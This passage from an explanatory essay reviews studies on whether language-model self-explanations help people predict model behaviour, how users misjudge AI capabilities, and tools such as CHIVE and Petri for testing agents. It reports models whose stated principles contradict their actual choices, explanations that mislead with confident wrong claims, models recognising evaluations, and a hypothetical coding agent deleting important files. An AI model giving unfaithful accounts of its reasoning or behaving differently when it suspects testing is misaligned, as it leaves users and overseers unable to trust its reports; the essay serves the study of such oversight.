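Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the predictor had to say how the model would judge another patient who differed in one or two details. The predictor's gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Averaged across models, it was 43% for diagnosing diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

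Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

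The predictors in that study were other language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people on explanations from GPT-4. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

People did best when an explanation stated a rule that also settled the second question. Other explanations included persuasive but irrelevant details, which led some people to abandon a correct prediction. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results are better evidence that explanations make people overconfident. Newer models might explain themselves more usefully than GPT-4. But when Hong and Roth gave the same questions to a language model, its predictions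 matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may not apply to human readers.

Longer explanations don't seem to be more useful. Hong and Roth's model predictors improved about as much with short justifications written after the answer as with step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues reached the same general conclusions when they used models' reasoning instead of their explanations. Both studies used short questions, so they provide little evidence on whether visible reasoning helps someone follow an agent through hours of work.

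A model might be able to explain itself better than an outsider could. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a particular model's behaviour, and found that models were no better at predicting themselves than each other.

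Training made the predictions more accurate, including on types of prompt the models had not been trained on. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes similar training, in which a model learns to state how its answer would change without a certain hint. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weaker predictors and misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

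### What people infer from a few answers

People often try an agent on a few tasks and guess how it will do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate.

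For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A program trained on their responses predicted that they would change it 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People sometimes generalised too far. After seeing a model solve an economics problem, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model released in 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

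Vafa and colleagues used their program to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and compared these estimates with the models' real answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. This is plausible, since a capable model gives people more successes to generalise from, but the models' scores differed very little when wrong answers counted more heavily.

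People guess badly partly because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 maths problems and found that its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed at something easy than at something hard.

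Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned the result each time. The AI was worse than humans at the easy problems and better at the hard ones. Even so, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box" (p = 0.016). A coding agent with a human-like style may therefore make it harder for users to learn where it fails.

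*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people similarly expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

People don't always react more strongly to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams an AI tool had tried to draw, then asked how much they would pay to use it. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which may have made the pattern of errors easy to see. A bid also reflects how useful someone expects a tool to be overall, and two people could bid the same amount while expecting it to fail on different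 diagrams.

Some of an agent's decisions have no single right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. Someone who would never delete an unfamiliar file may similarly assume that a coding agent wouldn't either.

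### Transcripts, behaviour tests and published descriptions

Before using the agent, a cautious user could read transcripts of what it has done with unfamiliar files in the past. Searching these is easier than searching recordings of a car with ASQ-IT, because nobody has to label the transcripts before the user can search for the command that deletes a file. A word search will miss behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as making up a result, but another language model can read the transcripts and look for it.

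Karvonen and colleagues built a program, CHIVE, that reads a model's responses in this way and then investigates what caused them:

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Change the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each change.
4. Have another model judge how well the results support the proposed cause.

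In one case, the model Gemma had to explain a short piece of code that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters called "max" and "min", which didn't work as their names suggest. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30 responses.

An investigation costs about one or two dollars. For the invented coding agent, CHIVE could remove "don't interrupt me" from the instructions and show that the agent starts asking about files again, but only if one of the original prompts contained that phrase or something similar.

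Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that translate or break down a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict the effects of changes to a prompt better than it could from the transcript alone. At least for this purpose, users who can't see a commercial model's internal activity may not be at much of a disadvantage.

If past sessions don't include a dangerous situation, a tester can create one. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates this. One language model plays the user and simulates the agent's tools, the agent responds over many turns, and another model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. A tester could have Petri play an impatient user whose project contains important files with odd names. The simulation has to be convincing, since an agent might behave differently if the text suggests it is being tested. Mayne and colleagues occasionally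 saw signs that models recognised the study's questions as an evaluation.

Testers also need to run enough tests to catch rare failures. In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate how many random questions someone must ask to be confident that a system rarely gives ridiculous answers. By the same kind of calculation, if an agent deletes an important file in one session out of a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing this. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that explanations can reduce the number, because a good explanation also answers many similar questions that nobody asked. This works only if the agent acts as its explanation implies, and GPT-4's answer about pork belly shows that a model may not.

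Reading a published description of the agent takes less effort than any of these tests. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution explaining how its Claude models should behave and why. For example, when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it probably affects what the models do, but it doesn't measure how often Claude behaves as intended.

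Such a description can still help a user decide what to test. If a company states that its coding agent should ask before deleting anything important, the user can set up projects with unfamiliar files, vary the wording of the instructions and count how often the agent asks. If the agent asked less often when the instructions included "don't interrupt me", the test would show a difference between what the company intended and what the agent does.
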